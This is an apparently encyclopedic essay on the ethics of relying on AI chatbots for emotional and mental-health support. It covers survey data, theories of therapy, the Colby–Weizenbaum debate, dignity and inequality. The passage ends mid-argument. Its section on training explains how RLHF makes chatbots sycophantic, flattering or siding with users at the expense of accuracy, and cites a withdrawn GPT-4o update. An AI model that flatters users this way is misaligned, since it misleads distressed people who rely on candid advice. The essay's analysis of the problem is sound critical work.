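# The ethics of delegating emotional and mental-health support to AI, and the risk of replacing human reflection

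## What people ask of chatbots, and how therapy is thought to work

Emotional support from AI means using a chatbot for listening, comfort, interpretation or advice about personal distress, whether or not the person has a disorder. People confided in ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, in the mid-1960s, but the practice became common only after late 2022, when the release of ChatGPT let anyone with a phone have a fluent conversation with a computer. People now talk to chatbots about their grief, anxiety, quarrels and decisions, and psychologists, philosophers and lawmakers disagree about whether they should.

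Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different goods as one: relief from distress, the quality of a relationship (with a therapist, a friend or possibly a machine), and reflection. Reflection is a person's own work of noticing what they feel, interpreting it, judging it and deciding what to do. People often get one of these goods without another. Someone can feel much calmer after a conversation without understanding anything new, and a good friend can leave them feeling worse but thinking more clearly.

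### The systems and the requests

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, takes questions on any subject and was not built as a treatment. A therapy chatbot is designed to deliver psychological treatment. Older ones, such as Woebot, walked users through prepared exercises, while Therabot, from a laboratory at Dartmouth College, uses a language model to write each reply. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, gives the user an AI character for ongoing friendship or romance.

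The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025) covers both purpose-built systems and generic chatbots. This is sensible, since users ignore the distinction and will tell ChatGPT to act as their therapist. But evidence about one kind doesn't apply as easily to the other. A trial of Therabot shows how its users fared, while most people who want support are using something else. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.ai. The survey included no questions about therapy chatbots.

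KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 11% of adults had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition. The same share had used it to get advice or coping skills, presumably with much overlap between the two groups. About 10% had used it to compare treatments, 9% to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion, and 7% to help decide whether to see a professional. Talking through concerns was thus nearly as common as looking up information. Privacy is part of the appeal. In Pew Research Center (2026), 35% of chatbot users said they use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about, though the question covered all kinds of health.

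The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed US psychologists. Of these, 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional. Some had patients who turned to chatbots for friendship (22%) or an intimate relationship (13%). These are the percentages of psychologists with at least one such patient, so they don't show how common these uses are among patients or, as Scientific American pointed out, among the public. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with relevant experiences to report may have been more likely to respond.

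Surveys rarely ask about the more ordinary requests. One user types out a grievance and wants only to be heard. Another pastes in an argument with a partner and asks who was in the wrong, or asks for a text message that will end the argument. The ethically important difference between these requests is how much they leave the user to do. Someone who vents must still decide what to make of the grievance, while someone who sends a ready-made message has handed over the interpreting, the judging and the wording. Critics worry about over-delegation, which means handing to another person or a system reflective work whose value depends on doing it oneself. That worry applies far more to the ready-made message than to venting.

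### How many people do this

Estimates run from a tenth of adults to a third, and nobody need be wrong.

In a February 2026 Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice". Ten percent said yes, which is 20% of chatbot users, since only about half of adults use chatbots. Four percent of adults, or 8% of users, said they use them for companionship. Within days of that survey, KFF asked 1,343 adults a broader question: whether they had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. Sixteen percent said yes. Someone who once used AI to look up the symptoms of bipolar disorder would count toward KFF's figure but might well answer no to Pew's question.

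The highest figure counts only people who use the technology. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. If "nearly a third" held for the 49% of American adults whom Pew counts as chatbot users, it would come to about 16% of all adults, the same as KFF's figure. The match may be luck, since the definitions differ, but it shows how "a third" and "one in six" can describe the same population. The share is also higher among adults who have mental health conditions and use language models. Nearly half of them use the models for support, according to a study cited in a *JAMA Psychiatry* article that the Center for Deployment Psychology quotes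 in *By the Numbers* (2026).

Young people use chatbots this way more than older people do. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the figure for young adults in its title, and 28% of those aged 18 to 29 answered yes to KFF's broader question. There are two main estimates for adolescents. For Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, and found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. A month later, the research organisation RAND surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Its *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives a figure of 19.2%, close to the 19.8% who had received counselling from a professional.

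Age explains some of that gap, since use was more common among RAND's 18-to-21-year-olds than among its younger teenagers. The wording probably explains more, because RAND asked about advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". A fifteen-year-old who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam could say yes to that without thinking of it as emotional support. Some teenagers may also have hidden their use from Pew, whose contractor recruited them through their parents. In RAND's survey, 63% of users had told nobody about their use.

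RAND's figure a year earlier was 13.1%, so use appears to have risen by more than 40%. Some of the rise could be due to a change in the survey's wording. PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* reports that the earlier question avoided clinical terms and asked about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous". Stress, a common complaint among students, seems to have been added later, but that one word is unlikely to account for the whole increase.

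Of these young users, 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though RAND cautions that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter more than the quality of the guidance. Adults under 30 in general use chatbots for support more than any other age group, but they are also the most likely to think chatbots harm lonely people. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 49% of them said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 23% said the reverse.

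### How therapy is thought to work

Any claim about whether a chatbot can do a therapist's job assumes some account of what that job is, and psychotherapists do not agree on one. Most accounts draw on four ingredients, which can be illustrated by the case of a man who has not driven since a car crash.

The therapeutic alliance is the bond between patient and therapist, together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. According to *The Ethics of Automating Therapy* (Burley, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), many therapists consider it essential for progress. Here it means that the man trusts the therapist, that both want him to drive to work again, and that he accepts the unpleasant steps on the way. Practising skills is the part most like a course. He learns to notice the thought "I will lose control of the car", treat it as a prediction, and check it against what happens, with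 homework between sessions. Then he has to face what he avoids. He sits in the parked car, later drives round the block, and stays with the fear long enough to learn that the disaster doesn't happen, or that he can bear the feeling.

An interpretation is a proposal about meaning. The therapist suggests that the man avoids driving because he feels guilty about his injured passenger. The man has evidence that the therapist lacks, and in good practice he tests the idea against his memories and may reject it. If he merely accepts the interpretation, he skips that test. Philosophers call it narrative deference when people let another party's account of their experience override their own.

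Researchers have strong evidence that therapy helps and much weaker evidence about which ingredient does the helping. Patients who report a better alliance do tend to improve more, modestly but across many kinds of treatment. The trouble is that people who are getting better also warm to their therapists, so the arrow may point partly the other way. Those who favour the alliance as a cause point out that rival therapies for depression, with quite different techniques, produce similar results, as one would expect if a shared ingredient did the work. (It is also what one would expect if there were several routes to the same place.)

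The evidence for skills has a similar problem. Cognitive behavioural therapy, the best-known skills-based treatment, combines several components. When researchers have removed some of them and compared the reduced version with the full treatment, it has often done about as well, so it is hard to credit the missing skills with patients' recovery. Facing what one avoids has the strongest support, especially for phobias and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Researchers disagree about whether it works because fear wears off with repetition or because the patient forms a new memory of safety that competes with the old memory of fear.

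Interpretation is the most contested of the four. A patient can find a false story about themselves as soothing as a true one, so their relief does not show that the interpretation is correct.

These disputes affect what one should expect from a machine. If therapy works mainly by teaching skills, a program can set exercises as well as a workbook can, and perhaps better. If it works mainly through the alliance between therapist and client, a chatbot's value depends on whether a bond with software can help in the same way. The evidence on avoidance is a reason for caution about any helper, human or not, that is always available and always reassuring. Clinicians who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder regard constant reassurance-seeking as part of the illness.

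### How a language model comes to sound warm and to agree

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. That writing includes novels, advice columns, internet forums and self-help books, so the model picks up the phrases people use to console and insult one another. At this stage it will continue a cruel passage as readily as a kind one.

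A chatbot's manner comes from later training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers increasingly get improvements from techniques applied after the initial training. A standard one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to many such choices. This model gives every reply a score, set so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the replies' scores. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

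Raters like warmth, so training makes the chatbot warm. They also slightly prefer agreement. Suppose raters compare replies that are equally good except that one sides with the user, and they choose that one 55 times in 100. The fitted difference in score is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. That difference is small, but training reinforces whatever raises the score, and siding with the user is an easy way to raise it in almost any conversation. Even if no one intends it, the result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, and the company traced part of the fault to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

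Sycophancy is likely to be worst on personal matters. A rater who knows the answer to a sum can mark down a reply that flatters a wrong one, but nobody has the right answer to "Was I right to stop speaking to my brother?", and the chatbot has heard only one side. Raters also judge a reply straight after reading it, whereas a useful remark from a therapist can sting for a week. Sycophancy is not inevitable, though, because developers can instruct raters to reward candour or train against flattery directly.

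### Degrees of delegation, and what ethicists have worried about

The psychologist Elizabeth Stade and colleagues have proposed a three-step scale for how much of therapy is handed to a machine. As Burley and colleagues describe it, an assistive system takes over limited, concrete tasks, such as booking appointments, taking a history or writing up session notes. A collaborative system does more, for instance advising patients or following up on a treatment plan, under some supervision by a therapist. A fully autonomous system treats the patient with no human oversight.

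The scale measures how much a therapist hands over to the program. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her divorce has no therapist, so she falls at the autonomous end by default, with a product that nobody designed for the purpose. The scale doesn't measure how much of her own thinking she hands over, since an autonomous program could do nothing but ask her good questions, while a closely supervised one could tell her what her feelings mean.

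That second kind of loss has had little attention in the ethical literature. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 scoping review by Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, maps what the field has discussed. It covers 101 articles on conversational AI in the role of therapist and groups their concerns into ten themes.

| Concern | Share of the 101 articles | Typical worry |
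|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | 61.4% | Companies may sell or misuse what users confide |
| Safety and harm | 51.5% | Poor responses to suicidal users, bad advice, dependence |
| Justice | 40.6% | Biased systems; unequal access to good care |
| Effectiveness | 37.6% | Whether the treatment works |
| Responsibility and accountability | 30.7% | Who answers for a chatbot's advice |
| Empathy and humanness | 28.7% | Simulated compassion in place of the real thing |
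| Explicability, transparency and trust | 25.7% | Nobody can explain why the system gave a reply |
| Anthropomorphization and deception | 23.8% | Users believe that a person, or something that cares, is there |
| Health care workers' jobs | 15.8% | Machines displace therapists |
| Autonomy | 11.9% | Manipulation; treatment advice based on values the patient does not share |

Autonomy comes last, with twelve articles, four of which mention it only briefly. Most of the discussion concerns outside pressure, such as a chatbot steering users towards purchases or technical experts imposing their own idea of what is appropriate. One concern in this group is therapeutic misconception, a user's mistaken belief that a product offers the care, confidentiality or duties of a therapist. The articles hardly mention that people might willingly stop doing their own thinking about their lives.

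The table counts how often writers raised each topic, which does not show how important the topic is, and only 11 of the 101 articles used empirical methods. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues ran their final search in September 2024, so the table leaves out later work. They looked for articles on systems acting as therapists, and only ten of the 101 dealt solely with use outside clinical care, where most people now use these systems.

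People take four positions on whether AI should give emotional support. Some argue that it should, because many people who need help get none, and what counts is whether they end up better off. Others hold that therapy requires another person, so a machine cannot provide it, however good its words are. A third group argues that people should not hand over their own uncomfortable reflection, even to a chatbot that comforts them flawlessly. A fourth would accept AI for limited tasks, provided that a clinician supervises and stays responsible for the patient.

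## The case for offering AI support: unmet need and results

People have argued for machine therapy for about as long as there have been chatbots. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, announced a program that could hold a therapeutic conversation by typed text. McCorduck (2020), in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, a memoir of early AI research at Stanford, recalls that patients in state psychiatric hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, thought a machine they could talk to at any time would be an improvement, whatever its faults. He and his colleagues imagined one computer system handling "several hundred patients an hour". In a passage that appears in The New Yorker's *Talking to Ourselves* (2023), they added that the human therapist "would not be replaced" and would help to design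 and run the system.

*An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (Selmi, Klein and colleagues, 1982) reports that almost everyone who used Colby's programs felt annoyed or frustrated, because the computer often failed to answer pertinent questions. The team's own program, MORTON, relied mainly on multiple-choice questions because it could interpret so little of what patients typed. In 1991 Colby released Overcoming Depression, a program for home computers that he hoped would relieve an overloaded psychiatric system, according to The Nation's *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy*. For decades his argument depended on software improving, and modern language models can at least answer pertinent questions.

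Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, objected to machine therapy even if it were to "cure" people (*A Response to John McCarthy*, 1976). Colby called this sort of objection "pseudo-moralizing" and argued that it would be immoral to forgo what the technology could offer. Ranisch and Meier (2026), who recount the dispute in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy*, call Colby's position "computational pragmatism". On this view, withholding a useful program harms people just as releasing a harmful one does, but the harm is harder to see because the people affected stay in the same state as before.

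A pragmatist judges a chatbot by whether talking to it benefits a person in distress, regardless of whether it understands them. Ranisch and Meier compare chatbots to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful without imitating legs or wings. Experiments can test whether chatbots help, so the pragmatist position is unusually easy to refute. If chatbots turn out not to help, or to do more harm than good, a pragmatist has no reason left to offer them.

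### The size of the gap

The World Health Organization estimates that more than a billion people, about one in eight, live with a mental health condition. The median country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to WHO figures released in September 2025 and reported in *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Low-income countries have barely more than one worker per 100,000, while high-income countries have more than 60, according to WHO's *World mental health today*. Spending on mental health varies even more, from as little as four cents per person in low-income countries to up to $65 in high-income countries.

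One in eight is roughly 12,000 people in every 100,000, so a country with average rates of illness and 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people has over 900 people with a condition for each worker. A therapist with 25 appointments a week could give a weekly session to fewer than 3% of them. Many of the 900 have mild conditions and don't want therapy, but many of the workers aren't therapists. Even with 60 workers per 100,000, there would be about 200 people with a condition for each one.

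Direct figures on who gets treatment are scarcer. eMHIC's *Over One Billion People Living With Mental Health Conditions*, a summary of the WHO's findings, reports that fewer than 10% of people with psychosis in low-income settings receive treatment, compared with more than 50% in richer countries. However, Health Policy Watch's *WHO's latest data reveals a billion people worldwide are living with mental* notes that only 22 countries supplied enough data to estimate psychosis coverage. Chatbots are also poorly suited to treating psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. The workforce figures are better evidence for Colby's side, since a shortage of workers also limits care for depression and anxiety, which are much more common.

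Suicide killed an estimated 727,000 people in 2021. The United Nations aims to cut suicide deaths by a third by 2030, but on current trends they will fall by only 12%, according to UN Geneva's *WHO sounds alarm mental health conditions soar past one billion* (2025).

The gap is limited as evidence for offering AI support, for two reasons. Where therapists are scarcest, people are also less likely to have a good phone and a reliable connection, so chatbots will reach them last. And the WHO counts conditions, but many people who talk to ChatGPT about a quarrel or a bereavement have no disorder and may instead lack a friend. Burley and colleagues cite an estimate that one person in ten worldwide is lonely and friendless, and training more psychologists would do little to change that.

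### Benefits that don't depend on a shortage

Even if there were enough therapists for everyone, they would not be available at all hours, and somebody would have to pay for each hour of their time. Selmi and colleagues noted in 1982 that a computer is available at any hour on any day and treats more patients for much less money. They also expected therapy to grow more expensive relative to work that machines have sped up, because one highly trained person does everything from the initial interview to the end of treatment, so productivity hardly rises. With software, an extra conversation costs very little.

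A chatbot can also speak the patient's language, which in many places the nearest therapist can't. It doesn't lose its temper either, and Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026) suggest in *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?* that patients who exhaust the patience of human carers may do better with an automated system.

Marginal Revolution's *Why even 'perfect' AI therapy may be structurally doomed* (2026) presents the argument that AI therapy is "too available". Ordinary therapy is typically limited to one session of 45 or 50 minutes a week, and even therapists who take crisis calls are careful to maintain that limit. According to this argument, the limit is part of the treatment. A developer could program a chatbot to stop after fifty minutes, but Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren question who would choose it when an unlimited one is easily available. The people who most need to practise boundaries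 may be the least likely to know it. A doctor who prescribes the program can set limits, but requiring a doctor removes much of the program's advantage in access.

AI support benefits someone who has a panic attack on a Sunday night, but its benefit is less clear for someone who opens the app forty times a day. These users differ in how habitually they use the app, and average figures on access don't measure that.

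### Confiding without shame

People noticed early that it can be easier to tell things to a computer. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could be alone with ELIZA. During a demonstration of Colby's program at Stanford, the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov mentioned that he was tired of being away from home, and was soon typing intimate worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and others watched. Besides such anecdotes, Selmi and colleagues cite several studies from the 1970s and around 1980 in which patients willingly gave a computer sensitive information, and some preferred it to a clinician.

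Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren argue that confiding in a machine can protect a person's dignity, as well as being convenient. They draw on the philosopher Suzy Killmister, who divides dignity into three strands. Personal dignity comes from living up to the norms people set for themselves. Social dignity comes from meeting the norms of one's community and so keeping its respect. Status dignity depends on whether others give a person the treatment owed to someone in that position, such as a patient or simply a human being.

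A man who thinks it disgraceful to let another person see him fall apart may avoid therapy because it would require him to do that. If he confides in a chatbot instead, nobody sees him, and he gets some help while keeping his personal dignity. For this kind of dignity, it is enough that he trusts the system to keep his secret.

His social dignity depends on the secret actually being kept, not only on trust. If his employer or neighbours learn of his breakdown, he may lose their respect, however unfair that is. As a patient, he also has a claim to confidentiality, so careless handling of his data wrongs him even if no gossip follows. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren cite a study of 578 mental health apps, 44% of which shared personal health information with third parties, and they call the market's current handling of information undignified. The dignity argument therefore supports a well-protected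 system, which most users don't have.

The man's rule may also be part of his problem. A chatbot lets him get relief while the rule stays in place, whereas telling a therapist, and finding that the therapist doesn't despise him, might have weakened it. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren acknowledge that therapy may require this kind of trusting disclosure. Confiding in a chatbot presumably prepares some users to tell a person and lets others avoid ever doing so.

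They also argue that leaving people in mental distress on waiting lists is itself disrespectful, and that faster access can therefore serve dignity even when the help comes from a machine.

### Compared with what?

Critics often compare chatbots with a skilled therapist who has time for the patient. Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum (2026), in *Against What Standard?*, call this "idealized comparator bias", because most patients can't see such a therapist. They want regulators to judge an AI tool by its net harm compared with what people can get now, which may be a waiting list or no treatment. They also want regulators to count the harm of keeping a useful tool off the market, which current rules leave out.

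The psychiatrist John Greist, who worked with Selmi on MORTON, described a computer program for obsessive-compulsive disorder in Psychiatric Times' *Physician fills niche self administered psychotherapy programs*. He said it helped patients at least as much as medication did, but substantially less than the very best behaviour therapists, whom fewer than 10% of people can get to. For the other 90%, the comparison with those therapists is irrelevant.

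Colby used the same reasoning against the charge that machines dehumanise patients. According to Selmi and colleagues, he replied that herding thousands of people into hospitals was already dehumanising, and that computers might give them back some individual attention.

Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum also object to "perfection asymmetry bias", the habit of tolerating flaws in human therapists while demanding perfection from AI. Therapists have cognitive biases and gaps in their knowledge, and they reason inconsistently, yet governments license them without systematically tracking how their patients fare. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren add that fake warmth can be worse from a human than from a machine, because a therapist who makes fun of clients after hours shows them contempt, whereas a machine merely doesn't care about them.

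It seems right to compare AI with the real alternatives, but people without a therapist may still have help from a sister, a priest or a good self-help book, and many low moods lift with time. The alternative also differs between users of the same product. One person may use the app while waiting six months for a first appointment, while another uses it instead of keeping an appointment she already has.

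The demand for equal standards is less convincing. An incompetent therapist harms the people on one caseload, while a fault in a popular chatbot can reach millions of users in the same week. This difference in scale is a good reason, unrelated to prejudice against machines, to ask for more testing before release. Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum do have a strong point about outcome tracking. If regulators should know whether a chatbot's users get better, they should also know whether therapists' patients do.

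### How much substitution the case can bear

The woman who cancels her appointment is an example of substitution, which means using AI in place of human help the person would otherwise have had. The pragmatist's case can still hold with some substitution, and how much depends on a few quantities. The following example uses invented numbers to show how they interact.

Put every effect on one scale, such as points of improvement on a measure of wellbeing. Let b be the average benefit of the chatbot to its users, B the benefit of human care, s the share of users who give up human care for the chatbot, and h the average harm that the chatbot does. Each user gains b and suffers h on average, and the share s also loses B. The net benefit per user is therefore

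b − sB − h

which reaches zero when s = (b − h)/B. Suppose the chatbot is half as good as human care, with b = 0.30 and B = 0.60, and that h = 0.03. The limit is then 0.27/0.60, or 45%. If one user in ten gives up human care, the average user is still 0.21 better off. If six in ten do, the average user is 0.09 worse off.

The limit depends heavily on the inputs. A weak chatbot with b = 0.10 would fail once about 12% of its users gave up human care. If the available human care is mediocre, with B = 0.30, the limit rises to 90%, which expresses the argument about comparators in numbers. Some users may also start therapy because a chatbot suggested it, and they should be subtracted from s.

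An average doesn't show who gains and who is harmed, though. With the original numbers, a user who had no other help gains 0.27, while one who leaves a therapist loses 0.33. At the 45% limit these gains and losses cancel out, but they fall on different people. An average harm of 0.03 could also mean a slight annoyance for everyone or a catastrophe for very few. If b comes from a symptom questionnaire, it measures relief from distress but not changes in the user's relationships or capacity for reflection.

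In practice s is the hardest quantity to find. Surveys of who uses chatbots seldom establish what the users would have done otherwise.

### Two tiers of care, and the pressure for something better

Many people who accept this arithmetic still dislike the prospect of poor people getting machines while rich people get therapists. *Mirroring and Pseudo-Empathy* (Damage magazine, 2025) criticizes developers for marketing Therabot as a technological solution to an economic and social problem. A chatbot doesn't change the shortage of clinicians for working-class and poor patients, or the fact that clinicians who accept insurance, especially public insurance, earn far less than those who take private fees.

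Mental-health care already has two tiers, and people in the lower one often get no care at all. Selmi and colleagues observed in 1982 that only people with money or insurance could afford therapy. Taking a chatbot away from someone who can't afford a therapist doesn't reduce this inequality in a way that person would welcome.

That reply works well for people who choose a chatbot when they have no other option, but badly for a clinic that replaces its counsellors with one. Under Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren's third strand of dignity, people have a claim to health care as patients and as human beings, and meeting a machine at a time of desperate need may fail to give them the respect they are due. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren conclude that replacing humans can harm patients' dignity, while adding machines to human care need not. Colby promised to add machines to human care, but the efficiency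 he described would allow either arrangement. A system that handles hundreds of patients an hour lets a hospital treat more people with the same staff, or the same number with fewer staff, and the hospital's budget will strongly influence which it chooses.

The other objection is that if chatbots ease people's distress, fewer of them will complain about waiting lists, and governments will feel less pressure to pay for care. This could happen, but past spending gives little reason to count on that pressure. The median government spends 2% of its health budget on mental health, according to PAHO, and that share hasn't changed since 2017, even though chatbots like ChatGPT weren't available for most of that time. It is also distasteful to withhold help from people who are suffering now so that their suffering will persuade governments to spend more later.

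Still, the objection points to a weakness in Colby's argument. He said that the need for care "will always outstrip the manpower", as if the shortage were unavoidable. The WHO's figures suggest that much of it is a matter of money, since rich countries have some 60 times as many workers per person as poor ones. What people can "actually get" depends partly on what their governments have decided to fund. A health ministry that cites its own waiting lists as the reason to buy chatbots is comparing them with a shortage it helped to create, and it could fairly be asked to keep hiring as well.

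## The case that therapy requires another person

Someone who thinks therapy requires another person can accept everything Colby said about waiting lists and still object to using a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum came to this view after watching people use a program he had built for a different purpose. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he wanted a platform for research on conversation, especially on how people interpret and misinterpret what they read.

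### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA was a general program that ran on interchangeable scripts, and its therapist was a script called DOCTOR. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a script as a list of keywords with rules attached. If a user types "I am worried about my exams", a rule for "I am" keeps the words that follow, changes "my" to "your" and puts a stock phrase in front, so the program prints "How long have you been worried about your exams?" If the user then types "It seems that you dislike me", another rule picks out "you" and "me", drops the opening words and produces "What makes you think I dislike you?" When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a remark that would suit anything, such as "Please go on", or returns to something the user typed earlier.

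The program did not use the meaning of the words to form its replies. A user who typed "I am a Tuesday" could get the reply "How long have you been a Tuesday?" Once the program found a keyword, it also discarded everything after the next comma, so "I am tired, and my father is dying" might produce a question about being tired.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. He modelled the script, which he later called a parody, on the followers of Carl Rogers, who reflect a patient's statements back without directing the conversation. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users likewise supplied the knowledge and insight they thought they found in it.

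Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time, yet she sent him out of the room so that she could use it alone. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote in 1967 (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). By 1976 he had concluded that very short exposures to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

"Delusional" is a strong word for what Weizenbaum saw. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and nobody thinks they mistake the diary for a friend. Her request suggests that she had something personal to type, but it doesn't show what she believed about the program or whether it helped her. Weizenbaum never properly tested ELIZA's effects on patients. The published record of conversations is not fully reliable either. Berry and Ciston found several differently worded versions of the famous dialogue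 between ELIZA and an unhappy young woman, and they think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation.

The psychiatrists' reaction also troubled him. In a 1972 interview with Pamela McCorduck, he described many of them as "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop the program for psychiatric use.

### What Weizenbaum argued in 1976

Weizenbaum had little doubt that someone could build a working therapy program. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that "there are some human functions for which computers ought not to be substituted". He included therapy because it is "a human function that involves interpersonal respect, understanding and love". Ranisch and Meier, who quote both passages, take him to mean that a machine ought not to replace the therapist even if it achieved the medical result.

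This argument is about substitution, so it clearly rules out replacing a clinic's counsellors with software. It's less clear how it applies to a man who types to a chatbot at night because he has nobody to talk to, since the chatbot replaces no one.

The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* quotes a weaker argument from the same book. Weizenbaum wrote that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Building a wise computer would answer this objection but not the one about respect, understanding and love.

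Weizenbaum gave some of his reasons in a reply to John McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford who couldn't see what was wrong with a machine that cured people. He answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. He thought that many surgeons, after years of treating patients as things to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that a patient in computer therapy would likewise learn to see himself as an object, and he doubted that anything with this effect should be called a "cure". Leonardo's *The Silicon Shrink* (2025) describes a similar fear about therapists, that if people accept a program as good enough, they will come to think of healers as information processors.

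Researchers could test some of these predictions by Colby's own methods, for example by asking patients how they see themselves after a course of computer therapy. If the patients felt no more like objects than readers of a self-help book do, the fear about self-image would look unfounded. No trial could test the wider claim that machine therapy would change what a whole culture takes a human being to be. Apart from its predictions, the argument rests on the principle that some kinds of respect and love must come from someone. Many people find that obvious, but the reply to McCarthy contains little to persuade anyone who doesn't.

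Weizenbaum's earlier work complicated the part of his argument about understanding. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that neither humans nor machines can achieve absolute understanding, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. By that standard, a therapist's understanding is partial too. He later answered that a computer, however intelligent, learns about the world differently from a person and so will always be alien to certain human concerns.

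### Whether the listener has to feel anything

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, develops that answer in her statement for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A chatbot was never small and dependent, she writes, and it doesn't fear illness or death. She argues that because it has no body, it has nothing at stake and therefore no "standing to talk about fear, love, or loss". She calls what it offers "pretend empathy" and the conversation "one-on-none". She believes that patients heal by being heard by someone, and that a program can store what they say without hearing them.

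The psychologist Robert Levenson, writing in the same report, divides empathy into knowing what another person feels, sharing that feeling, and acting to help. Chatbots can often name an emotion from a written description, and they can help in a few ways, such as suggesting whom to call. Turkle's objection is mainly about sharing the feeling. Nobody has shown that language models feel anything, but it's unclear how much therapy depends on the therapist's feelings. A tired therapist may feel very little for the last patient of the day and still notice what matters, and a 30-year-old therapist with no children can treat a bereaved mother.

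Turkle could answer that the childless therapist has lost other people, and that the tired one could still be moved if the patient said something terrible. In this version of the argument, the patient needs a listener who can be moved, even if the listener feels little on a given afternoon. This seems to me the most plausible version, though it makes what an AI lacks harder to detect in any one session.

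Colby replied that a program need only "deliver the requisite simulated conversational goods". The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem made a related criticism in 1980. As Ranisch and Meier summarise it, Weizenbaum had confused whether a machine can replicate a human ability with whether it should. This is a little unfair to Weizenbaum, who granted that the machine might work and objected anyway. It is a stronger criticism of the empathy argument, which moves quickly from what a chatbot lacks to what it should not do.

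The pragmatists' comparison with aeroplanes works when people can describe their goal without mentioning the means. A passenger wants to be in Paris, and a patient with a driving phobia wants to be able to drive. But a widow may want somebody to know what her husband was like. Her goal includes a listener, so a better simulation of listening would not meet it.

Psychologists have also defended artificial empathy on its own merits. In *In Praise of Empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) ask how a chatbot's expressions of empathy make people feel, and set aside whether the chatbot feels any empathy itself. Human empathy is tiring, and people give more of it to those who resemble them. A chatbot doesn't tire, and it can respond just as warmly to someone most listeners would dislike. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge serious pitfalls but think artificial empathy could improve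 people's lives. They make a good case that warm words are useful, but they don't answer Turkle, who thinks part of the value of a therapist's attention is that a person was willing to give it.

### Answering for an interpretation

Another argument concerns responsibility for what one says. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes rational conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, so listeners may rely on the claim, and the speaker owes them reasons if they ask. Critics of machine therapy have used this account to argue that a chatbot only appears to take part in the game.

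In the earlier example of the man who hasn't driven since his crash, his therapist suggests that he feels guilty about his injured passenger, and he asks why she thinks so. She has to give evidence, such as his habit of changing the subject whenever the passenger comes up, or withdraw the suggestion. If she is wrong, she may lose some of his trust. A chatbot can produce the same suggestion and give reasons when asked. According to the argument, it still hasn't committed itself to anything, because it is producing statistically likely text and has no attitude towards what it owes him.

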